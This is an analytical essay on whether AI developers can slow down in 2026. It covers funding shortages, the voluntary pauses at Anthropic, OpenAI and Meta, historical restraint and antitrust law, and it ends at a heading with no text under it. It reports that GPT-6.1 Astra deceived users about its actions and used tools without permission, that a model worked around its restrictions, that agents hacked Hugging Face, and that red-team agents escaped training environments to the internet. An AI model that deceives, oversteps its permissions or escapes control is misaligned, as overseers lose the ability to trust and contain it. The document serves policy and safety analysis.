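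Their point about chip lifetimes is stronger than their estimate of the gap. They calculate the revenue companies need by dividing yearly capital costs by the return investors require, so $350 billion at 15 per cent becomes $2.3 trillion. But a 15 per cent return on $350 billion is only $52.5 billion. The $2.3 trillion figure would be right if companies could spend no more than 15 per cent of their revenue on equipment, but that is a different assumption, and fast-growing companies often spend more.

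Kshirsagar and Chen use a forecast of $200 billion to $300 billion in AI revenue for 2030, but by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic alone was taking in revenue at a rate of $68 billion a year. They also thought that models had stopped improving much, so customers would soon find most of them good enough. Anthropic's reliance on its newest models suggests that customers don't yet find most models good enough.

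Spending has grown too. Kshirsagar and Chen cite a forecast that eight large technology companies would invest over $300 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's commitments alone were nearly three times that, though spread over many years, and Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares. Companies that sell shares to pay for data centres need patient investors, and investors were becoming less patient. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo says that AI has not yet paid off financially for American companies outside the technology industry. If buyers of AI tools came to agree with him and cut their budgets, funding for AI could quickly run short.

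A shortage of outside money would force the developers that depended on it to slow down at about the same time, even if they didn't trust each other. That is an advantage over a pledge, which developers could break. Their finances are also closely connected. Google and Amazon both own shares in Anthropic, supply it and resell its models. The International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI proves less profitable than expected, in which share prices fall, debts become harder to repay and promised revenue never arrives.

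Short-lived chips would make the effect stronger. A developer that can't afford new chips loses about a third of its computing power in a year if chips last three years, and about a sixth if they last six. After the telecommunications crash of 2001, new companies could buy cables that kept working for decades, but Kshirsagar and Chen point out that worn-out AI chips would be of little use to anyone.

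A severe shortage would therefore probably slow development more than any pledge a single developer has made so far. But it would take time to affect Anthropic, because the company has enough cash for several quarters of heavy losses and has already reserved much of its computing power. A moderate shortage might do little. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, thinks total spending on AI would survive even a 90 per cent price cut as long as use kept growing at its current pace.

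A shortage of cash would also be a poor way to make AI safer. It would give developers a reason to release models sooner, since new models bring in revenue, and to cut safety research, since its returns are unclear. Google and Meta could keep funding research from their advertising income while companies like Anthropic cut back. The race would then continue among fewer companies, which would have survived because they had other income rather than because they were careful.

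## What happened when developers slowed down or paused in 2026

A shortage of money would force developers to slow down, but in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each chose to hold back some of their work. Their experience is the closest thing to a direct test of whether a developer that slows down alone loses customers, staff and capital.

### What the companies had promised in writing

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, the company pledged to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leading American companies are rarely more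 than a few months apart, so the rule may hardly ever require a pause.

Under OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, the company may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the danger has really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to remain more careful than the rival.

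A careless competitor can thus give both companies a reason to relax, but neither rule requires them to become stricter when competitors do. In an assurance game, a developer would also have to hold back once the others did. Anthropic made this kind of offer in June, saying it would slow down if others verifiably did. *When AI builds itself* (2026) explains that the company wouldn't go first because less careful developers would carry on, so a pause by one company would mainly change who was in the lead.

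This reasoning accounts only for the time lost to a pause. A leading developer that stopped and explained why would also tell governments and rivals about the danger, and some might act on it. In Gan's model of three developers, for instance, the other two slow down when one does. But a company can probably make such an announcement only once, because if nobody followed, it would have lost its lead and people would pay less attention the next time. Anthropic's argument is more convincing for a halt of many months than for the pauses developers tried.

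### What each developer held back

Most of the slowdowns came after models got out of test or training environments and into other organisations' systems, or after tests showed that new models were unusually good at breaking into software. The table lists the voluntary slowdowns.

| Developer | What it held back | For how long | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, spring | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | Until the summer, when its successors were in use | Sales of other models; access for selected organisations |
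| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Product work and other research |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller runs |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments and outside cyber evaluations | Several weeks for the environments | Other training |
| Meta, by September | Release of a Muse model | Unclear | Its advertising business |
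| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Sales and new releases |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | Still held back in mid-November | Release of GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Anthropic, by November | Pretraining of a new base model, to protect it from theft | More than a month | Sales |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Smaller research projects and new releases |

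The last two rows may describe the same delay.

The table leaves out that summer's government restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Those cases provide little evidence of what a developer will do by choice, but one of them is the only case in which customers lost access to models they were already using.

### Keeping a model from customers

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could use its hacking capabilities to find and repair flaws in their own software. Of all the slowdowns, this is the clearest case of a developer giving up sales for safety, since many other customers would presumably have paid for the model. Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled in the second quarter. Calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises how capable it is, so the company may have recovered some of the lost income.

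OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to interpret. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had planned to launch the model in October and expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*, the model was better at complex tasks in internal tests but worse at staying within users' limits. It sometimes deceived people about what it had done or used outside tools without permission.

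A company that buys an agent to handle its invoices doesn't want one that ignores instructions and hides that it did. OpenAI might therefore have held this model back even if it cared only about its reputation with customers. An obedient, popular model that was dangerous to outsiders would be a harder test. Mythos Preview came closer to that case, because the main worry was what its users might do with it.

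A day after it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released a mid-range model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance* reports that OpenAI said Sol nearly matched GPT-6 Astra in programming and professional work at one-fifth of the price. The release probably kept customers from leaving, but it may not have replaced the lost income. A customer that moved all its work from Astra to Sol would pay a fifth as much, so OpenAI would need five times as much use to earn the same.

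OpenAI's own figures suggest that the new Sol was also more reliable than GPT-6 Sol, the model it replaced. In the company's stress test of how safely models operate a computer, the new Sol failed 4.3 per cent of the time, compared with 17.4 per cent for GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, did better than both, failing 2.4 per cent of the time.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes "holding back" GPT-6.1 Astra and models like it when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards, though some news reports called Astra cancelled. If OpenAI eventually releases a corrected version, it will have lost some months of sales from one product. If it never does, it will also have lost the money it spent on training, though it can still use what it learned.

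Meta's delay is the least documented. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg mentioned in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, and implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down (ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). He could fairly argue that a company can hold back a risky model without waiting for an agreement, but Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so a delay threatens it less than it would threaten Anthropic, which gets "substantially all" of its revenue from AI.

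### Stopping the training itself

OpenAI's first pause was in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. The model often runs code and uses other software during this stage, which gives it opportunities to do damage. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI says it stopped this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It had first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and then examined each piece of work before letting it resume.

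Amelia Glaese, who oversees research and safety at OpenAI, said researchers could not continue until their work met the new requirements, however long that took (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). This rule changes the usual incentive inside a company, because researchers whose experiments are waiting for a secure environment want it finished.

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety. Separately, OpenAI had stopped using one new model internally after the model worked around its restrictions during long tasks. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) suggests the slowdown on Astra may have been the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

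Forlini also reports that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. On 7 August, the company decided that Astra might have reached that level. It kept its commitment in part, continuing the Astra training and tests that met its new security rules and pausing much of the rest. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, on the day OpenAI described these measures, it also said it was rewriting the framework. It did not cite any rival's release as a reason to relax its requirements.

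OpenAI acknowledges in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but the delay was short. It restarted its largest run on 28 August and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after concluding that the model might be at the Critical level. The training run behind the model used more than 100,000 graphics chips and was OpenAI's largest so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had already spent much of what the model would cost, so it had a strong reason to finish the safeguards quickly.

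The September pause was wider but shorter. It covered training, evaluation and any use of tools by OpenAI's most capable models, except for work that the company allowed to continue under tighter controls. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It did not announce this until 23 October (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)), so a rival that wanted to pause only for as long as OpenAI did could have stayed paused three weeks longer than it intended.

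OpenAI used the 11 days partly to have teams of its own AI agents try to break out of the training environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from some of the environments and reached the live internet. The company says it fixed the flaws before resuming, and that it found no easy route out that its monitors would have missed. A short pause like this can improve safety because engineers can fix known faults in days. It can do much less about a model's tendency to break rules, which researchers don't yet know how to remove.

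Anthropic also put off pretraining a new base model for more than a month while it strengthened its protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy to run it elsewhere. EconoTimes reported this from the prospectus in *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Theft would endanger the public, but it would also give a competitor the company's most valuable product, so shareholders could easily support this delay for commercial reasons.

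In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, around the same time that OpenAI was reviewing its own. This overlap matters when judging what either company lost, because neither slowed down while its nearest competitor worked normally.

### What rivals did in the meantime

Developers adopted some of the same precautions without any formal agreement. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models on stored copies of web pages and simulated websites instead of the open internet. Anthropic began restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced this, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). But OpenAI had already cut off access by the time it resumed training on 1 October, so it is unclear which company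 moved first. Both may have been responding to similar incidents rather than copying each other.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that a company acting alone would find this kind of isolation worthwhile, because he thought fully separating data centres from the internet would mean moving research teams into them. OpenAI instead built a large indexed library of web content for its models to use, which was cheaper. Once two leading developers accept similar restrictions, each also has less reason to worry that the other will gain from looser ones.

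Releases continued, however. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's September pause began. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna that week and GPT-6.1 Sol the week after, all before it resumed frontier training. The only change an ordinary customer might have noticed during the pause was the arrival of new models.

These cases provide little support for the fear that rivals will immediately overtake a developer that pauses. GPT-6 Astra came out after OpenAI's summer pause, and Mowshowitz still found it impressive enough to make Anthropic's models less attractive. But the leading companies' models are months apart at most, rather than days, so a two-week pause would rarely change their order. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead, and a developer only a month ahead would fall behind.

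### What the pauses cost

OpenAI says meeting its new security standards involved "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no total. Experts told Fortune in early August that the computing power used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The larger losses would be idle chips, engineers' time and delayed progress.

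Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of the cost of leaving computing capacity idle during a pause. In the first half of 2026, the company spent about $6.5 billion, or $250 million a week, on computing that did not serve paying customers. If a two-week pause had left all of that capacity idle, the company would have wasted $500 million, about 3 per cent of its revenue for the period. A pause in reinforcement learning alone would cost much less, because other research and free users would keep many of the chips busy.

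Progress didn't stop either. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in mid-August than at any time since the company began counting, although the largest run was still on hold. The number of experiments is an imperfect measure of progress, since researchers may learn less from a hundred small experiments than from one very large one, but it suggests that they found plenty to do. A pause in one type of training can shift effort to other work that also makes later models more capable.

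The lasting safeguards may reduce developers' output more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes additional computing power equal to about 20 per cent of the inference (the running of models) that it monitors. If a developer with a fixed number of chips used them all to run models and monitor them at that rate, it would get only five-sixths as much done. Over a year, it would lose the equivalent of almost nine weeks of work, more than four times the length of the August pause. The true loss is smaller because OpenAI doesn't monitor everything, and monitoring methods that need less computing power would reduce it further.

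Reported revenue gives no sign that customers left OpenAI because of its pauses, but the available figures may not be comparable. An Axios report at the end of September, based on unnamed sources, put the company's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. The Business Times had given a figure of over $40 billion in mid-August. If both were right and measured the same thing, revenue rose by up to three-quarters in less than seven weeks, during which OpenAI paused twice. That would be extraordinarily fast even with a successful new model.

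Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, notes. The percentages make this look worse than it was. Revenue rose by about $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, so the company added a fifth less new revenue than before. Its own slowdowns are one possible reason, but there are several others:

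- OpenAI and Anthropic both cut their prices during the quarter.
- Cheaper open models were improving. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, offers its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the cost of Opus 5.5.
- The export controls on two of Anthropic's models may have lasted into that quarter.
- Anthropic was trying to stop other developers from using its models' outputs to train their own. Those developers pay for the outputs, and Asianet Newsable reports that the company has not disclosed how much revenue the restrictions affect.

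The quarter's operating loss has little to do with pausing. Besides the expensive short-term computing, it included about $2 billion in non-cash costs for matching employees' charitable donations, according to *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Without that cost, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. A temporary discount on computing power from SpaceX may also have expired, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026).

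The third quarter is too early to show the full effect of a training pause. Customers buy finished models, and a training run that starts late in August may not produce a model to sell until the winter. By then, other events will also have affected sales. A company could compare how many customers it lost after a late release with how many it usually loses between releases, but no developer has published such figures.

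Investors might react sooner than customers. OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and the valuation it was seeking from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, according to market reports that 吕 cites. Some investors may have wanted a discount because of the shelved model and the repeated security failures. But falling technology shares and rising borrowing costs would have hurt OpenAI even if it had never paused, and Anthropic's valuation had fallen too.

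### Two readings of the same record

The encouraging interpretation is that developers can pause without serious commercial harm. OpenAI interrupted some of its most important training twice in three months, withheld a flagship model and remained a leading developer. Anthropic delayed training and still raised more money from its listing than any company before it. Nobody has reported a wave of customers or researchers leaving either company because of a pause. These outcomes are better than we would expect if stopping for even a fortnight would ruin a developer.

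The other reading is that developers can afford only the pauses that don't reduce their revenue. In every voluntary case, existing models stayed on sale. Work on products continued in August, and OpenAI released three models during the September pause. When it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, it had Sol ready to sell instead. On this view, the companies were willing to stop work that customers couldn't see, but only as long as customers didn't notice the pause.

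The second reading fits the details better, but it is no reason to dismiss the pauses. Many people want developers to slow frontier training, and pausing it costs a developer much less money if current products are left alone. If a developer can stop training for some weeks while still earning money from existing models, it can use that time to make its next model safer.

A pause can spare revenue only for a limited time, because a company like Anthropic depends so heavily on its newest models. A training pause that costs almost nothing in its second week could become very expensive in its sixth month, when the models on sale have aged and rivals have replaced theirs. Multiplying the cost of the two-week pause by thirteen would therefore give the wrong cost for half a year. The 2026 cases all fall within the period when a pause costs little, so they can't be used to tell when the cost would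 start to rise steeply.

They also don't show what would happen if one developer stopped while every other worked at full speed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all held something back within the same few months, and all the leading companies faced more scrutiny after the summer's incidents. A customer who left OpenAI for Anthropic because of OpenAI's caution would have found Anthropic being cautious too.

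OpenAI now says its safety requirements slow its releases in general, not only during pauses. Even so, it released at least four models in September. A company that delays one model in five gives something up, but it can still offer customers something new almost every week. A delay would be more informative if the delayed model were the company's only new product, because customers would then have to choose between waiting and leaving.

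### Amodei's promise on listing day

Amodei published a message on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. He promised that the company would pace training and deployment for as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", he wrote, according to Hindustan Times. He added that the listing had strengthened the company's finances and, as a result, its resolve.

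He is right about the finances in the short run. Anthropic expected to receive about $79.4 billion from the offering, on top of its existing cash, so it could survive a delay that would have bankrupted a smaller company. But the promise goes further than the company's written policy. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy lets Anthropic carry on if it lacks a significant lead, an exception that Amodei's message doesn't include. If a close rival were about to release a better model, the promise would require Anthropic to wait until it was confident of safety, even though the policy would let it continue.

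That conflict may arise soon. In its amended prospectus, Anthropic warns that future models could shortly reach one of the policy's risk thresholds, for AI that greatly speeds up AI progress. The threshold is two years of progress in a single year, measured against the average pace from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic says none of its existing models has been found to reach it. According to Shetti and Basil in *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit*, the company is also considering closer human supervision of some research decisions as its models take over more of the work.

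Anthropic would be unusually tempted to use a model that crossed this threshold, because the model could help it build the next one faster and because it would fear that rivals were using something similar. Keeping the promise would mean giving up that benefit inside its own laboratories, where customers and journalists couldn't see whether it had done so. Refusing to use the model for research would therefore test the promise much more than withholding it from sale.

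If a long pause made lenders doubt Anthropic's future revenue, the company could be short of chips when it was ready to start again. Digitec reports that the investment company Blackstone expects rating agencies to give Anthropic BB+, one step below investment grade, which would make borrowing more expensive. Some of Anthropic's suppliers also depend on outside finance, and Anthropic warns that without it they might deliver computing capacity late, charge more for it or not deliver it at all.

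Amodei did not specify how confident the company must be, and nobody outside it has to agree that it is confident enough. Anthropic could release a model early under commercial pressure while sincerely believing that the evidence was sufficient. Anthropic has said that its delay in pretraining will last until January, which allows an early test of the promise. The promise will deserve more trust if a rival releases a much better model in December and Anthropic still waits. If Anthropic starts early, it should have to explain what it learned about safety in the meantime.

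## Past technologies that were held back, and proposals for a joint AI slowdown

Amodei's promise covers one company, but whole professions and countries have occasionally held back from technologies that might have made money. People on both sides of the argument about AI cite these cases as evidence.

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by Grace's research group AI Impacts, collects cases in which somebody expected to gain a lot from a technology but left it alone because of the harm it would do to others. Grace's own list is broader and covers anything that safety or ethical worries have slowed drastically, including fracking, geoengineering and a good deal of medicine. For instance, the US drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

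### Four cases of restraint

In 1974, leading molecular biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following year, at a conference in Asilomar, California, they agreed on precautions that let most of the work resume. Nobody was yet selling anything made this way, and most of the scientists depended on public grants. The US government soon made similar precautions a condition of its grants. The pause did not prevent an industry from developing, and insulin made by modified bacteria was on sale by 1982.

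Human cloning has stayed off the market for much longer. Many countries ban it, and Grace points out that countries have avoided it without an explicit agreement. Few people would pay for a clone, so researchers had little to gain, and they had an obvious reason to stop because cloned animals often die young or are born with defects.

Nuclear power was worth much more, but many countries stopped ordering reactors after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl frightened the public and building costs rose. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France still gets most of its electricity from nuclear power.

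European farmers grow very few genetically modified crops, although farmers in the Americas have grown them on a huge scale since the 1990s. Europe held back because many consumers distrusted the food and governments blocked or delayed approvals, not because of any disaster.

| | Commercial value | Visible harm | Who had to hold back | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Large, but years away | None | A small group of laboratories | Moderate, through grants |
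| Human cloning | Small | Sick and dying animals | Laboratories in many countries | Hard until a birth |
| Nuclear power | Large | Major accidents | Each country separately | Easy |
| Modified crops in Europe | Moderate | None established | European farmers and seed companies | Easy, by testing plants |
| Frontier AI training | Very large and immediate | Break-ins, but no disaster | A few American and Chinese developers | Easier for large training runs than for research |

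Germany and the European Union (EU) gave up less than it may seem, because Germany could burn coal and gas or import power, and the EU imports modified soya for its livestock. Neither needed its competitors to follow. An AI developer has a harder choice, because its customers can switch to a rival that carries on. The scientists at Asilomar are the closest case of competitors stopping together, but they were competing for discoveries and prestige. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves while commercial rivals rarely do. It cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

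### The argument that valuable technologies arrive regardless

Barnett and colleagues argue that humanity develops roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever people choose. Each invention depends on earlier ones, and once those exist, somebody soon takes the next step. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to make aluminium. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both irrigated their fields, used currency and laid out streets in grids.

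On this view, nuclear power was easy to limit because other fuels do almost the same job. Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons a better test, since nothing else can replace them, and many countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread. They accept human cloning as a real exception, but say it would take decades or centuries to give a country a competitive advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. As examples of failed controls, they cite Britain's early 19th-century ban on exporting industrial machinery, which people evaded by smuggling out the designs, and US restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years.

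Nuclear weapons are a less convincing example than Barnett and colleagues suggest. Nine countries have them, and many others could have built them but didn't. Grace counts that restraint as one of the world's more impressive acts of coordination. Valuable inventions can also be slow to arrive. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

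Luke Drago, who co-founded an AI company, replies in *Technocalvinism* that people can still steer technological development by speeding up some technologies relative to others. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that Barnett and colleagues ignore humanity's growing ability to act deliberately as a group. Barnett and colleagues accept that delay may be possible, and most advocates of a slowdown seek only a delay, so neither Drago nor Kulveit has to show that people can give up AI forever.

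### How both sides choose their examples

AI Impacts finds its cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint comes about, but it can't show how often restraint succeeds, because nobody collects failed attempts at restraint as carefully. Barnett and colleagues have the opposite problem because they draw on inventions that people did make. An invention that two people could have made but nobody attempted leaves no patents to compare.

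Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, argues that unused technologies are so hard to study that we probably underestimate how often people chose restraint, and that we may also misunderstand their reasons. People may also give caution too much credit when a technology is held back. For example, high building costs would have reduced orders for nuclear reactors even if nobody had feared an accident.

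A fairer test would start with a list of technologies that looked both valuable and dangerous at some past date, chosen without regard to what happened next. Researchers could then count how many arrived on time, arrived late or never arrived. Without such a count, the historical cases show that restraint is possible, but researchers can't use them to estimate how likely it is for AI.

None of the four technologies offered savings in nearly as many kinds of work as AI does. A modified crop may save a farmer some spraying, and a reactor replaces one way of making electricity. Steam power, electricity and computers are closer to AI in breadth, and industrial countries did not give up any of them. That supports Barnett and colleagues on whether people will forgo AI altogether.

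But a slowdown in frontier training would require customers to give up much less. A hospital could keep its note-taking tool and wait longer for a better one, whereas Germany had to replace the power from reactors that were already running. Governments also made steam boilers safer without banning them. History is therefore stronger evidence against a permanent ban on useful AI than against a delay in the next model.

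### The employees' letter and Amodei's three steps

Until 2026, the best-known request for a joint slowdown was a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology. The letter asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

The signatories of the July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier" asked for less and were more closely involved in AI development. The Next Web reported that 1,134 AI insiders signed on the first day, asking Washington for a way to slow AI, and Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, later recorded 1,324 signatures. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan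 that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for slower progress now. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Two things changed his mind about slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet. An extra year or two to work on safety, he wrote, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

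1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banks sometimes have government supervisors working inside them in a similar way.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

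Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the other leading developers responded within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Zuckerberg's remarks about Meta's own delay suggest he was less persuaded.

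Only Altman's reply included a new commitment. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on a partisan site.

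### A speed limit for AI that builds AI

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a US law. InfoCom gives the most detail:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as of releasing them.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the most advanced models.
- Evaluators would have access like that of employees.
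- A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve later ones.
- The government could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

The waiting period is the most unusual of these, because it would slow work that customers never see. Suppose each new model halves the research time needed to build its successor. That research takes 240 days with the current model, so it would take 120 with the next one, then 60, then 30. During the waiting period, researchers have to work at the pace the older model allows. The table shows the days needed for three successive models, excluding training time.

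| | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 120 | 127 | 150 | 165 |
| Second model | 60 | 67 | 90 | 105 |
| Third model | 30 | 37 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 210 | 231 | 300 | 330 |

A 60-day wait adds a quarter to the time spent on the first model but doubles the time spent on the third. The limit therefore slows AI research only a little at an ordinary pace and much more if research begins to accelerate out of control, which is presumably why Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, with an exemption for safety work. In this example, that version would add only three weeks over three models.

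Freedom Bunker also reports that Anthropic has put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it is better at detecting misuse. That would hurt its business more than a delay customers can't see, particularly if Google keeps releasing models.

Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Some politicians want one, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control. Mowshowitz wishes Amodei would say whether he would support a pause that covered every developer, including those in China, since much of Amodei's objection is that someone else would build powerful AI first.

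### Antitrust law

American developers who agreed among themselves to slow down might be breaking the law. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. But when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering any justification, and a pact to stop building and releasing models looks a lot like a limit on output. Two bakers who agreed to close on Sundays would have the same problem, unless a by-law required them both to close.

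Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. An association of American engineers once banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because it contradicted the assumption behind the Sherman Act's basic policy, that competition is good for people.

Felstead applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, two AI governance researchers. Under the scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops working on it and the others pause similar models until the danger is under control. The legal risk is low if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and highest if they make a formal agreement. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between, because one company's failed test would still hold back another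 company's products.

The commitments, notifications, checks and penalties that make a pause credible also help to prove that the companies had an agreement. A company that lost an antitrust suit could owe three times the damage it caused. State attorneys general could sue even if federal officials promised not to.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reduce the uncertainty by issuing guidance on when a safety pause would get the more lenient treatment. Congress could remove most of it by requiring developers to stop at defined thresholds, because developers who obey a law aren't conspiring. In June, Felstead saw no sign that such a law was coming. Amodei's five principles would work through such a law, so he has chosen the form of slowdown that has the least legal risk but depends most on politicians.

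Antitrust law is an obstacle that only politicians and officials can remove. It explains why two chief executives who both want to slow down can't simply agree between themselves on a date to do so, though it hardly explains why a developer would not slow down alone.

### Checking that others have slowed down

Any joint slowdown also needs a way to catch cheating. A training run that uses 100,000 chips is hard to hide from someone who works in the building and can read the records, but a better algorithm that a few researchers test on a small number of chips is much easier to hide. Limits on large runs would therefore be easier to enforce than limits on research, and developers might respond by shifting effort from large runs to research.

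Embedded evaluators are meant to solve part of this problem. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. But by December, Mowshowitz found that the developers were letting evaluators in without giving them the full access of an employee. Even a company with nothing embarrassing to hide has a reason to limit access, because it has trade secrets to protect.

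He also doubts that reports and audits will have much effect. To comply with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, Anthropic wrote a safety document separate from the scaling policy it actually follows. If a company known for its caution does this, a less careful one could easily meet the law's paperwork requirements without changing how it operates.

Within a country, the main obstacle to verifying a slowdown is commercial, because outside evaluators can carry valuable ideas to a competitor. Governments could reduce this risk by licensing evaluators and punishing leaks. Between the United States and China, the obstacle is mostly political, because neither would readily let the other's inspectors into its data centres.

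### The US government's refusal

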